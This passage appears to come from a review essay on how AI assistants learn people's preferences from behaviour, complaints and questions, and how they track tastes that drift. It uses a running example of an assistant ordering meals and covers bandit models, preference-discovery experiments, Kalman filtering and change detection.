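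The comparison was also uneven. In the training data, the ideal-preference article scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the other article on how much people would ideally want to read it, and only about 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. Choosing it meant giving up little immediate appeal for a large gain by people's own standards. The result might be different when an article someone ought to read really bores them. The two models would also have picked the same article for about half the people in the training data, so many readers had no conflict to resolve.

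### Complaints as evidence in chat

Much of people's behaviour with a chat assistant consists of words. Some of their behaviour is deliberate feedback, such as pressing a thumbs-up button. Much more of it is ordinary conversation in which they rephrase a request, correct a mistake or complain.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. The researchers therefore looked for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in conversations. Of 88,920 real exchanges with ChatGPT, about 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% contained signs of satisfaction. The language model GPT-4 assigned these labels using criteria it had worked out from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the labels may reflect the standards of the few people who give such ratings.

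Wang and colleagues use the complaints as training data. They pair each answer that annoyed a user with a new one, which the model being trained writes after seeing the complaint. Training then makes the new answer more likely and the old one less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. With a 14-billion-parameter model and all the complaints, one round raised the win rate on a standard test of answer quality from 36.7% to 48.6%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 43.6% to 47.5%, so much of the improvement may just come from longer answers.

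The method works for improving a chatbot in general, but it can't confirm what a particular person wants, because nobody asks the people who complained whether the new answer was what they wanted. A complaint is good evidence against an answer but often gives little indication of what should replace it. If Alice reads a draft email and asks for something warmer, the assistant may have misread her, or she may have realized she wanted a warmer email only after reading the draft. She might also complain about a correct answer, such as a warning that her cholesterol is high.

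Praise can also mislead, since people sometimes approve of an answer that makes a decision for them. Silence is even weaker evidence, because a person who stops writing may have got what they needed or given up. About 83% of the conversations showed neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction.

### Should an AI follow behaviour even when it can read it?

Gabriel considers several things an AI system could align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and interests. He sees advantages in revealed preferences because the data is available and a system can use it to react in real time without waiting for instructions. But he also has practical and moral objections.

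Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives every outcome the same score fits any behaviour, because nothing the person does could then be a mistake. More realistically, Alice might keep choosing salad because she loves it, wants to lose weight or gets a discount at the salad bar. Behaviour also covers only the situations people have been in. An assistant could watch someone order lunch for ten years without learning what they would want in a medical emergency.

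Even if an AI knew exactly what a person wanted, it would still need a reason to act on it. People sometimes choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or give far too much weight to the present. They also have preferences about how other people live, and some of these are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little, so an AI that followed their choices would treat the effects of past deprivation as if they were personal taste.

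These objections count against treating behaviour as an authority on what a person wants, but most of them apply to statements too. People can ask for things that harm them, and can say that they want to see a rival fail. Gabriel considers following what a person would want if they were rational and informed. That would remove some errors, but the AI would have to correct the preferences it observes, and a fully informed person can still want something cruel. Kleinberg and colleagues make this kind of correction when they side with the reflective self. An assistant that did the same too confidently could refuse Alice's burger because of idealised preferences it had partly made up for her.

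### The weaknesses of asking

The best-known problem with stated preferences is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do or pay and what they do when the choice is real. People tend to overstate what they would do, and especially what they would pay. The prices people gave in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment have this weakness, since nobody had to subscribe. The researchers limited answers to $15 a month, partly because higher figures seemed unlikely to reflect what anyone would really pay.

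People also like to give answers that reflect well on them. A person may want to read more even-handed political reporting, or may only want to be the kind of person who does, and it's hard to tell which from a survey. Ratings also don't force a trade-off. Asked separately about price, taste, health and speed, Alice could call all four very important, and her answers wouldn't settle what her assistant should order. Her choice between a quick burger and a slow salad would be more informative.

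Answering questions also takes time, and people's answers get worse as they tire. Milli and colleagues asked each person about roughly twenty tweets, and even with attention checks they couldn't rule out that fatigue affected the answers.

However, asking people what they want can separate motives that behaviour alone can't. Suppose a car dealer sells only fast, expensive German cars and slow, cheap American ones. Even with unlimited sales records, we couldn't tell whether the buyers of the German cars care about speed or about where the car was made. In a survey, a researcher could describe a fast American car and ask those buyers whether they would want it.

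### Which evidence deserves more weight

The answer depends partly on what the assistant is trying to find out. Past behaviour often predicts what someone will do next better than their words do. The economist Daniel McFadden used people's earlier travel choices to forecast demand for the Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened. But predicting that Alice will accept a dessert is a different task from working out whether to offer her one, and a system that can do the first can easily seem able to do both.

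Behaviour also deserves more weight when the person knew what they were choosing, had good alternatives, and gave something up for it. A gym membership that someone uses every week and renews is better evidence that they want to exercise than a New Year's resolution. Choices made in advance are particularly useful, because there is less temptation then. If Alice orders Friday's lunch on Monday and picks a salad, that is probably what she wants on reflection.

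Words deserve more weight when the behaviour is quick and hard to resist, when the person may be mistaken about the options, or when the situation is new or rare. They are also the only direct evidence about options that no one has offered. Words deserve less weight when the question is hypothetical and one answer is more flattering. A specific statement about a choice the person is about to make, such as "no dessert tonight", is less likely to have these problems than a general one, such as "I want to eat better".

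The assistant should check how Alice came to order the burger at home before it decides that her explanation was false. If she searched for the restaurant herself, the order counts against what she said about her colleagues. If she tapped on a picture of a burger that the assistant had put at the top of the screen, the order is weak evidence of what she wants, because the picture probably influenced her.

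## How can an AI help someone who is still finding out what they want?

Alice's words and orders can show what she wants only if she knows it herself. She may have to try a dish she has never eaten, such as the Ethiopian stew, to find out whether she likes it. An assistant that orders her meals can make her more or less likely to try it.

### The assistive bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation by adapting the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the standard problem, a player faces several machines, or arms, with different payout rates that the player doesn't know. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees what it pays. Trying an unfamiliar arm gives information but may mean passing up a better payout from a familiar one.

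Regret measures how much the player loses by not pulling the best arm every time. If μ* is the best arm's average payout, μ_k is arm k's average payout, and T_k is the number of times the player has pulled arm k, then

regret = sum over all arms of (μ* − μ_k) × T_k

Suppose the arms are two dishes. Alice enjoys lentil stew 80% of the time and salad 50% of the time, but she doesn't know this yet. Each salad adds 0.3 to her regret, even if she enjoys it, so ten salads add 3.

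In the assistive version, the player has a helper, and each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an arm, going by what each arm has paid so far.
2. The helper sees the request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the helper pulled and what it paid.

The helper never observes the rewards. In Alice's case, the assistant has a record of what she asked for and what it ordered, but not of whether she enjoyed the meal. Her tastes stay the same throughout as she learns more about them.

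### When copying works and when it fails

Someone who already knows what they like is easy to help. Say Alice asks for stew 90% of the time and asks for salad the other 10% by mistake. Her assistant can simply order whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret is then finite, however long the arrangement lasts. Each inferior option adds at most

(μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)²

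where f* and f_i are the shares of requests for the best option and for the inferior one. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 the denominator is 0.4, so the limit is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, or two and a half unwanted salads in a lifetime. In an ordinary bandit problem, even the best strategies have regret that keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Helping someone who is still learning is at least as hard as the ordinary problem, because the helper can't know more about the rewards than a player who sees them. The researchers therefore begin with the modest standard that average regret per round should fall to zero over time. They prove that a helper can achieve this if the person most often asks for whatever has been most rewarding so far. The helper sets aside some rounds for trying every option, and these become less frequent but never stop. In all other rounds it orders the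 person's most frequent request. Alice then gets to know every dish, including those she would have given up on, and her occasional odd requests do little harm.

Without those trials, one bad meal can mislead both of them for good. Suppose Alice knows what salad is worth to her and always asks for whatever has the best average so far. She has high hopes for the stew, so she tries it first, but there is a 20% chance that she won't enjoy it. If she doesn't, its average is zero and she asks for salad the next day. Eating salad doesn't change the stew's average, so she keeps asking for salad. Her assistant copies her most frequent request, breaking ties by the latest one, so it settles on salad too. They lose 0.3 a meal from then on.

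Alice could have made this mistake on her own, but the assistant makes it harder to correct. If she became curious about stew after a hundred salads and asked for it, the assistant would treat her request as a slip and order another salad.

### A poor player who is easy to help

Chan and colleagues found that people who learn well by themselves don't always do best with help. The exception involves a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, in which a person asks for the same thing again after a good result and for something else after a bad one. If Alice followed it with these two dishes, she would switch after one stew in five and one salad in two. In the long run, 29% of her meals would be salads, no matter how much experience she had.

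With the right helper, however, she can do as well as the best possible player who sees every payout. The proof covers cases where every result is simply good or bad. Each request then reveals whether Alice enjoyed her last meal, so the assistant can keep the same record as if it had seen the payouts itself. Here is a possible run:

| Round | Alice asks for | Salads enjoyed, as inferred | Stews enjoyed, as inferred | Assistant orders | Does she enjoy it? |
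|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salad | – | – | Salad | Yes |
| 2 | Salad | 1 of 1 | – | Stew | Yes |
| 3 | Stew | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Salad | No |
| 4 | Stew | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Stew | Yes |
| 5 | Stew | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Stew | Yes |
| 6 | Stew | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Stew | No |
| 7 | Salad | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | Stew | Yes |
| 8 | Stew | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 | Stew | Yes |

Alice asks for stew in round 4 because the salad disappointed her, and again in round 5 because she liked the stew. In round 7 she asks for salad because of one bad stew. On her own she would have switched, but the assistant has the whole record and orders stew again.

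Few people would put up with an assistant that did this. The result depends on treating Alice's requests as reports on whether she liked her last meal. An assistant could learn as much by asking her after dinner, and still order what she requested. The researchers also tested arrangements in which the assistant can see the person's choices only by letting them stand. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful there, because every request the assistant learned from also determined a meal.

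They also prove a limit on what any helper can do. For the helper to be wrong in at most a share f of cases by some round, the person's requests up to then must contain at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N options is best. With 16 equally likely dishes and a 5% error rate, this comes to 2.8 bits, out of the 4 that would identify the best dish outright. In simulations, people whose first five requests contained more of this information tended to have less regret when helped (the correlation was −0.82).

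### What trained helpers learned to do

In simulations, Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to help five kinds of artificial learner choose among four options in each of 50 rounds. The help improved results for all four kinds that weren't already close to optimal. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy.

In one version, the helper could either choose an option itself or let the person choose, and it could see what the person would pick only by letting them choose. The trained helpers first explored, choosing all the options about equally so that the person got to know them. Then they observed while the person chose. Finally, they picked the person's apparent favourite for the remaining rounds. Helpers trained on people who already knew their favourites skipped the exploration. For Alice, this would mean that her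 assistant should introduce several cuisines before it infers much from which one she asks for.

An AI that misjudges how a person learns can be worse than no help. In one experiment, researchers trained a helper on the assumption that people already know what they like, then paired it with five kinds of learner. It lowered the total reward of four of them. One kind of learner picked the best option so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A helper trained for that learner raised its total reward over 50 rounds by 2.13, while the helper that assumed knowledge lowered it by 3.95. For three of the five kinds, the helper that assumed knowledge estimated what the learner liked less accurately after watching five choices than after watching none.

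A helper that assumes the wrong theory of learning can also do harm. Helpers designed for one kind of learner sometimes harmed another, although the one trained for the mostly greedy learner above improved the results of all four imperfect kinds. The experiments used only artificial learners, so which theory fits real people is an open question. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), simulated people who are overly cautious about risk. The helper knew exactly how the bias worked and could see which type of outcome occurred, but where taking risks was the better strategy, it raised the average return only from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

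### Discovering tastes by trying things

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) explains that, on this view, biases can affect people's choices in unfamiliar situations, but with enough experience and incentive their choices come to reflect what they really prefer. Some of that experience may just be thinking. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone choosing between QR codes that pay one euro per black square. With no time to look, the person picks whichever code catches their eye, so the choice shows nothing about their preference for more money.

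Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, tested how well people do when they have to learn by trying. They had 646 people shop for ten imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value of 50 to 80 points, which the researchers converted into money. Participants at first saw only a rough estimate of each fruit's value and learned the true value by buying a unit. They could always buy bread instead, which they knew was worth 65 points.

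Participants contradicted their earlier choices less as time went on, but they didn't learn everything. Of those who had 20 rounds, only half tried every fruit, and three quarters tried nothing new in the last five rounds. About a third had tried everything that looked better than bread but had missed at least one fruit that was better. Participants also became too pessimistic, and by the last round they were undervaluing the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points on average. This is because people who overrate a fruit buy it and learn that they were wrong, but they may never buy one they underrate.

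Someone may keep making the same choice only because they have stopped trying alternatives. If Alice orders salad every day, her assistant should check what else she has tried before concluding that salad is her favourite. Delaney and colleagues predict in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) that people learn least about things that are rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. If a stew is usually sold in large portions, an assistant could help by finding a restaurant that sells it in small ones.

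How much someone learns about their tastes also depends on which items they try together. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who infers how much she likes each item from how much she enjoys combinations of them. Suppose Alice expects stew to be worth 4 to her and flatbread 6, when they are really worth 8 and 2. If she always has them together, she expects 10 and gets 10, so she discovers neither mistake. She learns the most when the items are served separately. A provider who doesn't know a person's tastes can best speed up learning by breaking up the usual combinations, and can best slow it down by continuing to serve the popular ones.

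### Questions that draw out unspoken wishes

A language model can ask Alice what she wants before she orders anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues ran an early test of this approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The model asked yes-or-no questions, open questions, or questions about specific examples, then predicted each person's answers to new cases. In most comparisons across the 388 participants, its predictions were better when based on interviews than on a paragraph people wrote about their own preferences. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

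Written instructions can be incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant probably wrote the first rule that came to mind, and seeing an example brought out something they hadn't thought to include.

GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how useful the answers would be. Newer systems often estimate a question's usefulness by its expected information gain, the amount an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty on average. If Alice's assistant is already sure that she eats meat, asking about it gains nothing. A yes-or-no question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly gains one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

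*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines this calculation with a language model. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much each consideration matters to the user, and can add a new consideration when the user mentions something the existing ones don't cover. In tests with simulated investors, it gave better early recommendations than previous methods, but mixing several types of question made its later results less stable.

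A system also has to decide when to stop asking. *VISTA* (2026) describes one that stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the expected gain from the first. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the language model decides when it has enough information to write down the person's preferences as rules. One user said they wanted drinks with meals "Cold, always". That rule is useful for someone who has tried the alternatives, but a system that follows it strictly will never find out whether the user would like a hot drink they haven't tried.

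### When the person has no answer yet

Asking questions works best when a person knows what they want but hasn't said it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverLLM* that people often don't yet know what they want when the AI asks. They describe someone who requests a personal essay with a unique tone. When the AI asks what kind of tone, the person doesn't know. They read one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, and only then realize that they want something restrained but still revealing.

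The researchers trained language models on simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from general ("includes an animal") to specific ("includes a tabby cat"). The user can ask only for what they have already discovered they want. They discover a more specific wish when the model asks about it directly or shows an example that fits, and sometimes after several attempts that come close. The model gains a point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to a point for being long-winded.

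In creative writing, this training raised one model's discovery score from 35% to 45%, compared with 39% for instructions alone. Instructions made a second model worse, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Training didn't improve the second model's performance on technical articles.

The evidence from real people is weaker. In a study of 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference is one person. Some users liked how the trained model seemed to anticipate what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming.

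People may also check an assistant's work less carefully after it has asked them questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied with the recommendations, but spent less time reviewing them and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to miss a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. So if Alice accepts a meal after answering questions about it, her acceptance is weaker evidence that the meal is what she wanted.

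### Does the assistant uncover a taste or create it?

Much of this research assumes that people already have preferences to discover. Chan and colleagues fixed the payouts, Delaney and colleagues assigned the values of the fruits, and Kim and colleagues gave their simulated users a complete tree of wishes. If people instead form their tastes partly from what they are shown, an assistant that suggests stew may create the preference for stew that it later reports.

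*Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) tested whether people discover fixed values of their own or move towards the prices they see. Tufano asked 200 people to taste a mixture of vinegar and the soft drink Lucozade, then say how much they would need to be paid to drink more. They were randomly divided into 32 groups and repeated the exercise six times, seeing their group's middle price each time. Each group moved towards its own price, whereas the groups' average prices should have stayed similar if people were discovering fixed values. Differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in prices in the first round and 57% in the last.

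This is good evidence that experience can shape what people say something is worth to them. It is less clear that experience changed their tastes, since someone can know exactly how unpleasant a drink is and still have no idea what would be fair payment for drinking it. Tufano cites other market experiments in which practice removed inconsistencies, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. But Sugden and his colleagues found that inconsistencies often persisted even when people had repeated experience and money at stake.

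Li and colleagues checked whether their interviews had shifted people's views, and found that people who talked to GPT-4 answered the test questions much like those who hadn't. This is reassuring about five-minute interviews, though comparing groups can't detect shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. The result also doesn't cover an assistant that makes suggestions for months. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when users begin with no direction at all, an assistant has more influence over what they come to want.

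Suggestions do shape tastes, but the best reply is that people have preferences about how this happens, as Franklin and colleagues proposed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar argument in emails that Sugden published. Kahneman rejected the idea that everyone has a complete and consistent set of hidden preferences, but thought that people often know which circumstances lead them to choices they would stand by. For example, most would rather decide when they are calm and have time to think. Alice may be happy for her assistant to shape her tastes by offering variety, but unhappy if it does so by repeating whatever a restaurant pays it to promote.

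Sugden doubts that people's judgements about this are as stable as Kahneman believed, and Kahneman himself accepted that people sometimes can't say which of their conflicting answers is the true one, so the reply can't settle every case. But an assistant can't avoid the problem by making no suggestions, because ordering salad every day also limits what Alice can come to like.

An AI assistant can at least make its suggestions less one-sided, and its developer can test how they affect users' tastes, as Tufano did. The developer can show similar users the same dishes in different random orders. If they end up with similar favourites, the order probably isn't creating their tastes. If their favourites depend heavily on what they saw first, the assistant should treat Alice's new love of stew as tentative and keep offering her other dishes.

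## How can a learning system keep up with preferences that drift?

Suppose Alice has discovered that she loves lentil stew, and her assistant has a year of orders and ratings that show it. Then she starts to go off it. The assistant now has to decide how fast to discount its old evidence. If it does so quickly, it will follow the change within days, but it will also react to every unusual meal. Discounting slowly avoids that overreaction, but Alice may be eating stew for weeks after she has stopped enjoying it.

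### Fast and slow forgetting

The simplest way to forget is to keep a running estimate. Say Alice rates each stew, and w is the assistant's estimate of how much she likes it. After each new rating x, the assistant calculates

w_t = (1 − a) w_(t−1) + a x_t

The forgetting rate, a, lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, the new estimate is nine tenths of the old estimate plus one tenth of the new rating. A rating from k meals ago has weight a(1 − a)^k, so its influence fades but never reaches zero.

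Even if Alice's liking for stew never changes, her ratings will scatter around it, and some of that scatter gets into the estimate. Each update multiplies the estimate's variance by (1 − a)² and adds a² times the variance of the noise. In the long run the two effects balance, and the estimate's variance settles at

a / (2 − a) × the variance of the noise

If her liking suddenly jumps to a new level, each rating removes a fraction a of the remaining error, so after n ratings, (1 − a)^n of the original error remains on average. The table assumes the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1 point.

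| Forgetting rate a | Standard error of the estimate | Ratings needed to remove 90% of the error after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 4 |

No rate does well in both columns. At one stew a day, a = 0.1 means three weeks of unwanted dinners, while a = 0.5 means less than one week. But at a = 0.5, a single rating that is 2 points too low by chance lowers the estimate by 1 point. The best rate depends on how much Alice's tastes change compared with how much her ratings scatter. In the kidney studies, people wavered far more than they drifted, which would favour a low rate.

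### Setting the rate from the expected drift

The Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s to track moving objects, turns that comparison into a forgetting rate. It needs two numbers: q, the variance of the real change between one observation and the next, and r, the variance of the noise in each observation. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out the general version and notes that the filter gives the exact Bayesian answer when the system is linear and both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution. With a single quantity to track, as in *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026), which uses the filter to follow how hard training questions are for a language model, it comes down to simple arithmetic. If P is the variance of the current estimate, the steps for each new rating are:

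1. Add q to P, because Alice's taste may have moved since the last rating.
2. Calculate the gain, K = P / (P + r).
3. Move the estimate towards the new rating by a share K of the difference between them.
4. Multiply P by 1 − K, because the rating has reduced the uncertainty.

The gain K plays the same role as a in the running estimate. A larger gain tracks genuine changes more quickly but suppresses passing fluctuations less (*Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization*, 2026). In the long run, K settles at the value for which K²/(1 − K) = q/r. A rate of 0.1 is therefore right if q is one ninetieth of r, and a rate of 0.5 is right if q is half of r. Setting q to zero brings back the assumption that preferences are static. If the filter also starts with no knowledge, the gain goes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the estimate is the plain average of every rating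 Alice has given.

Unlike a fixed rate, the gain also depends on how uncertain the assistant's estimate is. It starts high, when almost any rating is informative, and rises again after a gap in ratings. If Alice spends a month abroad, the filter adds q thirty times before her next rating. This raises the gain from 0.1 to 0.3, so her first stew rating after the trip counts three times as much as usual.

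The weakness is that the filter needs values for q and r. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies an extended version of the filter to pairwise comparisons, with noise levels that the researchers set by hand, partly to allow for annotators who mark the wrong option. When they raised one of these settings much above 0.0001, the model stopped learning. Comparisons also complicate the arithmetic because their noise varies. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a choice that goes one way with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.09 when p is 0.9.

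### Waiting for signs of a change

A system that forgets steadily discards a little evidence all the time, whether or not the person's preferences have changed. With change detection, the system instead keeps its whole record until it has strong enough evidence that the preferences have changed, and only then resets its estimate or starts learning faster.

A standard method is to keep a cumulative sum. Suppose Alice has been choosing salad over a burger 73% of the time, and her assistant has to detect whether that has flipped to 27%. It adds 1 to a running total for every burger and subtracts 1 for every salad, but never lets the total fall below zero. (The step is 1 because a burger is about 2.7 times as likely under the flipped preference as under the old one, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.) When the total reaches a threshold, the assistant concludes that Alice's preference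 has changed.

With a threshold of 5, a change detector would notice a real reversal after about ten meals on average and raise a false alarm about once in 490 meals. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts the delay to about five meals but produces a false alarm every 59 meals. Faster detection therefore means more false alarms, but between changes the system can use a far longer memory than steady forgetting allows.

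It works less well when preferences change partly or gradually. If Alice's share of salads drops only from 73% to 55%, the total tends to fall, so it reaches 5 only by luck, after about 45 meals. An assistant that forgets steadily would have been adjusting all along.

### Discounting old comparisons

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build forgetting into language model training. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's comparisons of responses without first fitting a separate reward model. The ordinary method counts every comparison equally, so if preferences have changed, old comparisons look like mislabelled data. Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's weight by a discount γ, slightly below 1, for every time step of its age. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new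 one.

The discount can correct the error in the earlier example, where a person preferred A in January and B in June, but the 300 January comparisons outweighed the 100 from June. If a comparison's weight is multiplied by 0.7 for each month of age, the January comparisons count as much as about 50 June ones. A now wins 40% of the weighted total, so the model correctly favours B, but its log-odds for B are only 0.40, compared with 1.39 from the June answers alone.

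For their theoretical guarantee, Son and colleagues set γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of features in the model, and B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences. A developer would have to know B in advance, which is difficult. The researchers knew how preferences would change because they created the drift themselves. In one experiment, one automated judge labelled the comparisons before a certain date and a different judge labelled those after it. In another, they calculated γ from the date of the switch.

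On these datasets, the discounted method picked the currently preferred answer up to 20 percentage points more often than the ordinary method did. The gap was largest when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. It was up to about 10 points when opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well. Just adding the date to the model's prompt didn't help much.

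Later work has tried to discount data by its content as well as its age. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) proposed a method for long conversations that discounts older messages faster when the user's latest message closely resembles an earlier one. The reasoning is that people who correct themselves often repeat their own words, as in "I love X" followed by "I don't love X". Suppose a message normally loses about 63% of its weight over eight turns. If a strong resemblance cuts the time scale from eight turns to two, the message loses 98% over the same period. The method exempts the developer's instructions and safety rules, which shouldn't fade as a conversation gets longer.

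Liao acknowledges that resemblance is only a rough sign of conflict. Someone who repeats "I love X" produces an even closer match, though their preference hasn't changed. Conflicting messages can also have almost no words in common, as in Liao's example of a user who loves spicy food and later mentions a stomach ache.

### Updating after every interaction

Those methods retrain a model on a stored dataset. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that learns as someone uses it. The system summarises product reviews and tries to emphasise what each shopper cares about.

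The system first sorts review sentences into ten themes, or aspects, and gives each user a set of ten weights that add up to 1. For each product it then picks sentences that match the weights without repeating each other, and a language model turns them into a summary. The user scores the summary from 0 to 1, and the system subtracts that user's usual score, so that a generous rater doesn't seem delighted by everything. It multiplies each weight by

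exp(learning rate × adjusted score × the aspect's share of the selected sentences)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose price and durability start at 0.5 each, and a summary that is 80% about price scores 0.3 above the user's average. With a learning rate of 1, price rises to 0.545 and durability falls to 0.455. A small minimum for every weight ensures that no interest disappears for good, since a weight of zero would stay at zero whatever the system multiplied it by.

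Roy and colleagues tested this on a simulated user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect to another. The weights lagged behind the change, but they recovered better when the system chose sentences partly at random than when it always chose the best match, because a system that shows people only what they used to like gets little evidence about anything else. The learning rate also shrinks over time, roughly halving whenever the number of interactions quadruples. That suits a user with settled tastes, but the longer someone uses the system, the more slowly it adapts when their preferences change.

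The simulated user's feedback came from the same ten aspects that the system uses, which gave the system an advantage. When the researchers used other sources of feedback, updating the weights raised the average score by only 0.0016 with a profile built from the other half of a user's history, 0.0047 with a separately built set of aspects, and 0.022 with a language model playing the shopper. The smallest gain may be so small partly because the starting profile was already almost right. Human participants preferred the personalised summaries in 70% of 259 comparisons, but they judged summaries written for a given scenario, which doesn't test whether the system can follow a change in preferences.

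Roy and colleagues also prove that the loss from drift grows with the total distance the preferences move. However, they measure that loss with the formula the system uses for learning, and they note that the proof doesn't show how closely the weights track what the user wants.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A person who starts to want longer answers from an AI probably still wants accurate ones. Forgetting at a steady rate weakens what the system has learned about both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, November 2026) proposes forgetting only where predictions have started to fail.

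Their system chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user. It predicts the user's rating of each answer and records how much evidence it has for each combination of features, such as length and formality. After showing an answer and seeing the rating, it does the following:

1. It reduces its uncertainty about answers with similar features, as any learning system would.
2. If its error was larger than its recent average error for that user, it adds uncertainty back, but only for that combination of features. The amount grows with the square of the error and can't exceed the uncertainty it started with.
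3. It updates the average error, which is a running estimate with a forgetting rate of 0.7.
4. When choosing the next answer, it gives a bonus to those it is uncertain about, and a larger bonus if it has been predicting that user badly.

Forgetting only the outdated features can save a lot of relearning if few have changed. The system describes users and answers with 128 internal features. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that when about five of these are out of date, forgetting everything equally requires adding about 25 times as much uncertainty to have the same effect on those five.

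They tested the system on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. After the first round of training, they reversed every rating from half the people, so that those people's favourite answers became their lowest rated. The table shows the average rating, from 0 to 1, of the answers each method chose after ten passes through the data.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
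| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| No learning after the reversal | 0.541 |
| Using only the last 200 interactions | 0.544 |
| Using only the last 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Losing 1% of all confidence at each step | 0.581 |
| Losing 0.1% of all confidence at each step | 0.614 |
| PEARL without step 2 | 0.616 |
| Resetting all confidence when errors pass a threshold | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |

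Most kinds of general forgetting did worse than adding no uncertainty back, and selective forgetting did best. When the researchers did not reverse anyone's ratings, PEARL did almost as well as always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating (0.681 against 0.684).

Several features of the experiment weaken this result. The short memories pool interactions from all the users, so the last 200 interactions include none from most of them. An assistant with a separate record for Alice might do much better with a window. PEARL's lead also came from replaying the same interactions. On the first pass, which is all a real user would experience, it was only 0.004 ahead of the method that always picks the highest prediction, a difference that could easily be chance. With a quarter of the users reversed instead of half, it was 0.013 behind.

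The reversal was also total for everyone it affected, so the test shows that the system can relearn some people's preferences while keeping what it knows about others. It doesn't show that the system can relearn how long Alice wants her answers to be without forgetting that she likes them formal, which is what it was built to do. When ratings shifted over three passes and then stopped changing, adding uncertainty back gained only 0.002.

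PEARL responds to a change within one interaction, but the table of forgetting rates shows that this also makes it sensitive to single odd ratings. With a rate of 0.7, one such rating moves the average error 70% of the way to the error on that rating. The system added back uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, so it was clearly reacting to more than rare changes of mind.

### Adapting a language model to a stream of text

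*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) uses text without ratings, which is harder to learn from but makes up most of what people give an AI. The system keeps a compact numerical summary of each user and turns it into a small set of extra weights for a language model, whose main weights stay fixed.

When a new batch of the user's writing arrives, the system mixes the old summary with a generic starting point. It then reads the new batch, revises the summary, and uses it to produce new weights in a single step. The mixing is a form of forgetting, and the system learned how fast to forget by training on many users' histories. The rate can differ between parts of the summary. An update takes less than a fifth of a second and the summary fills 8.7 megabytes, however long the history is.

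The system can also use change detection to decide when to update. For each batch, it measures how much worse the personalised model predicts the user's text than the same model without personalisation. It adds up these differences, never letting the total fall below zero, and updates when the total passes a threshold. This is the cumulative sum from the burger example. With a low threshold, the system made about half as many updates and lost hardly any quality.

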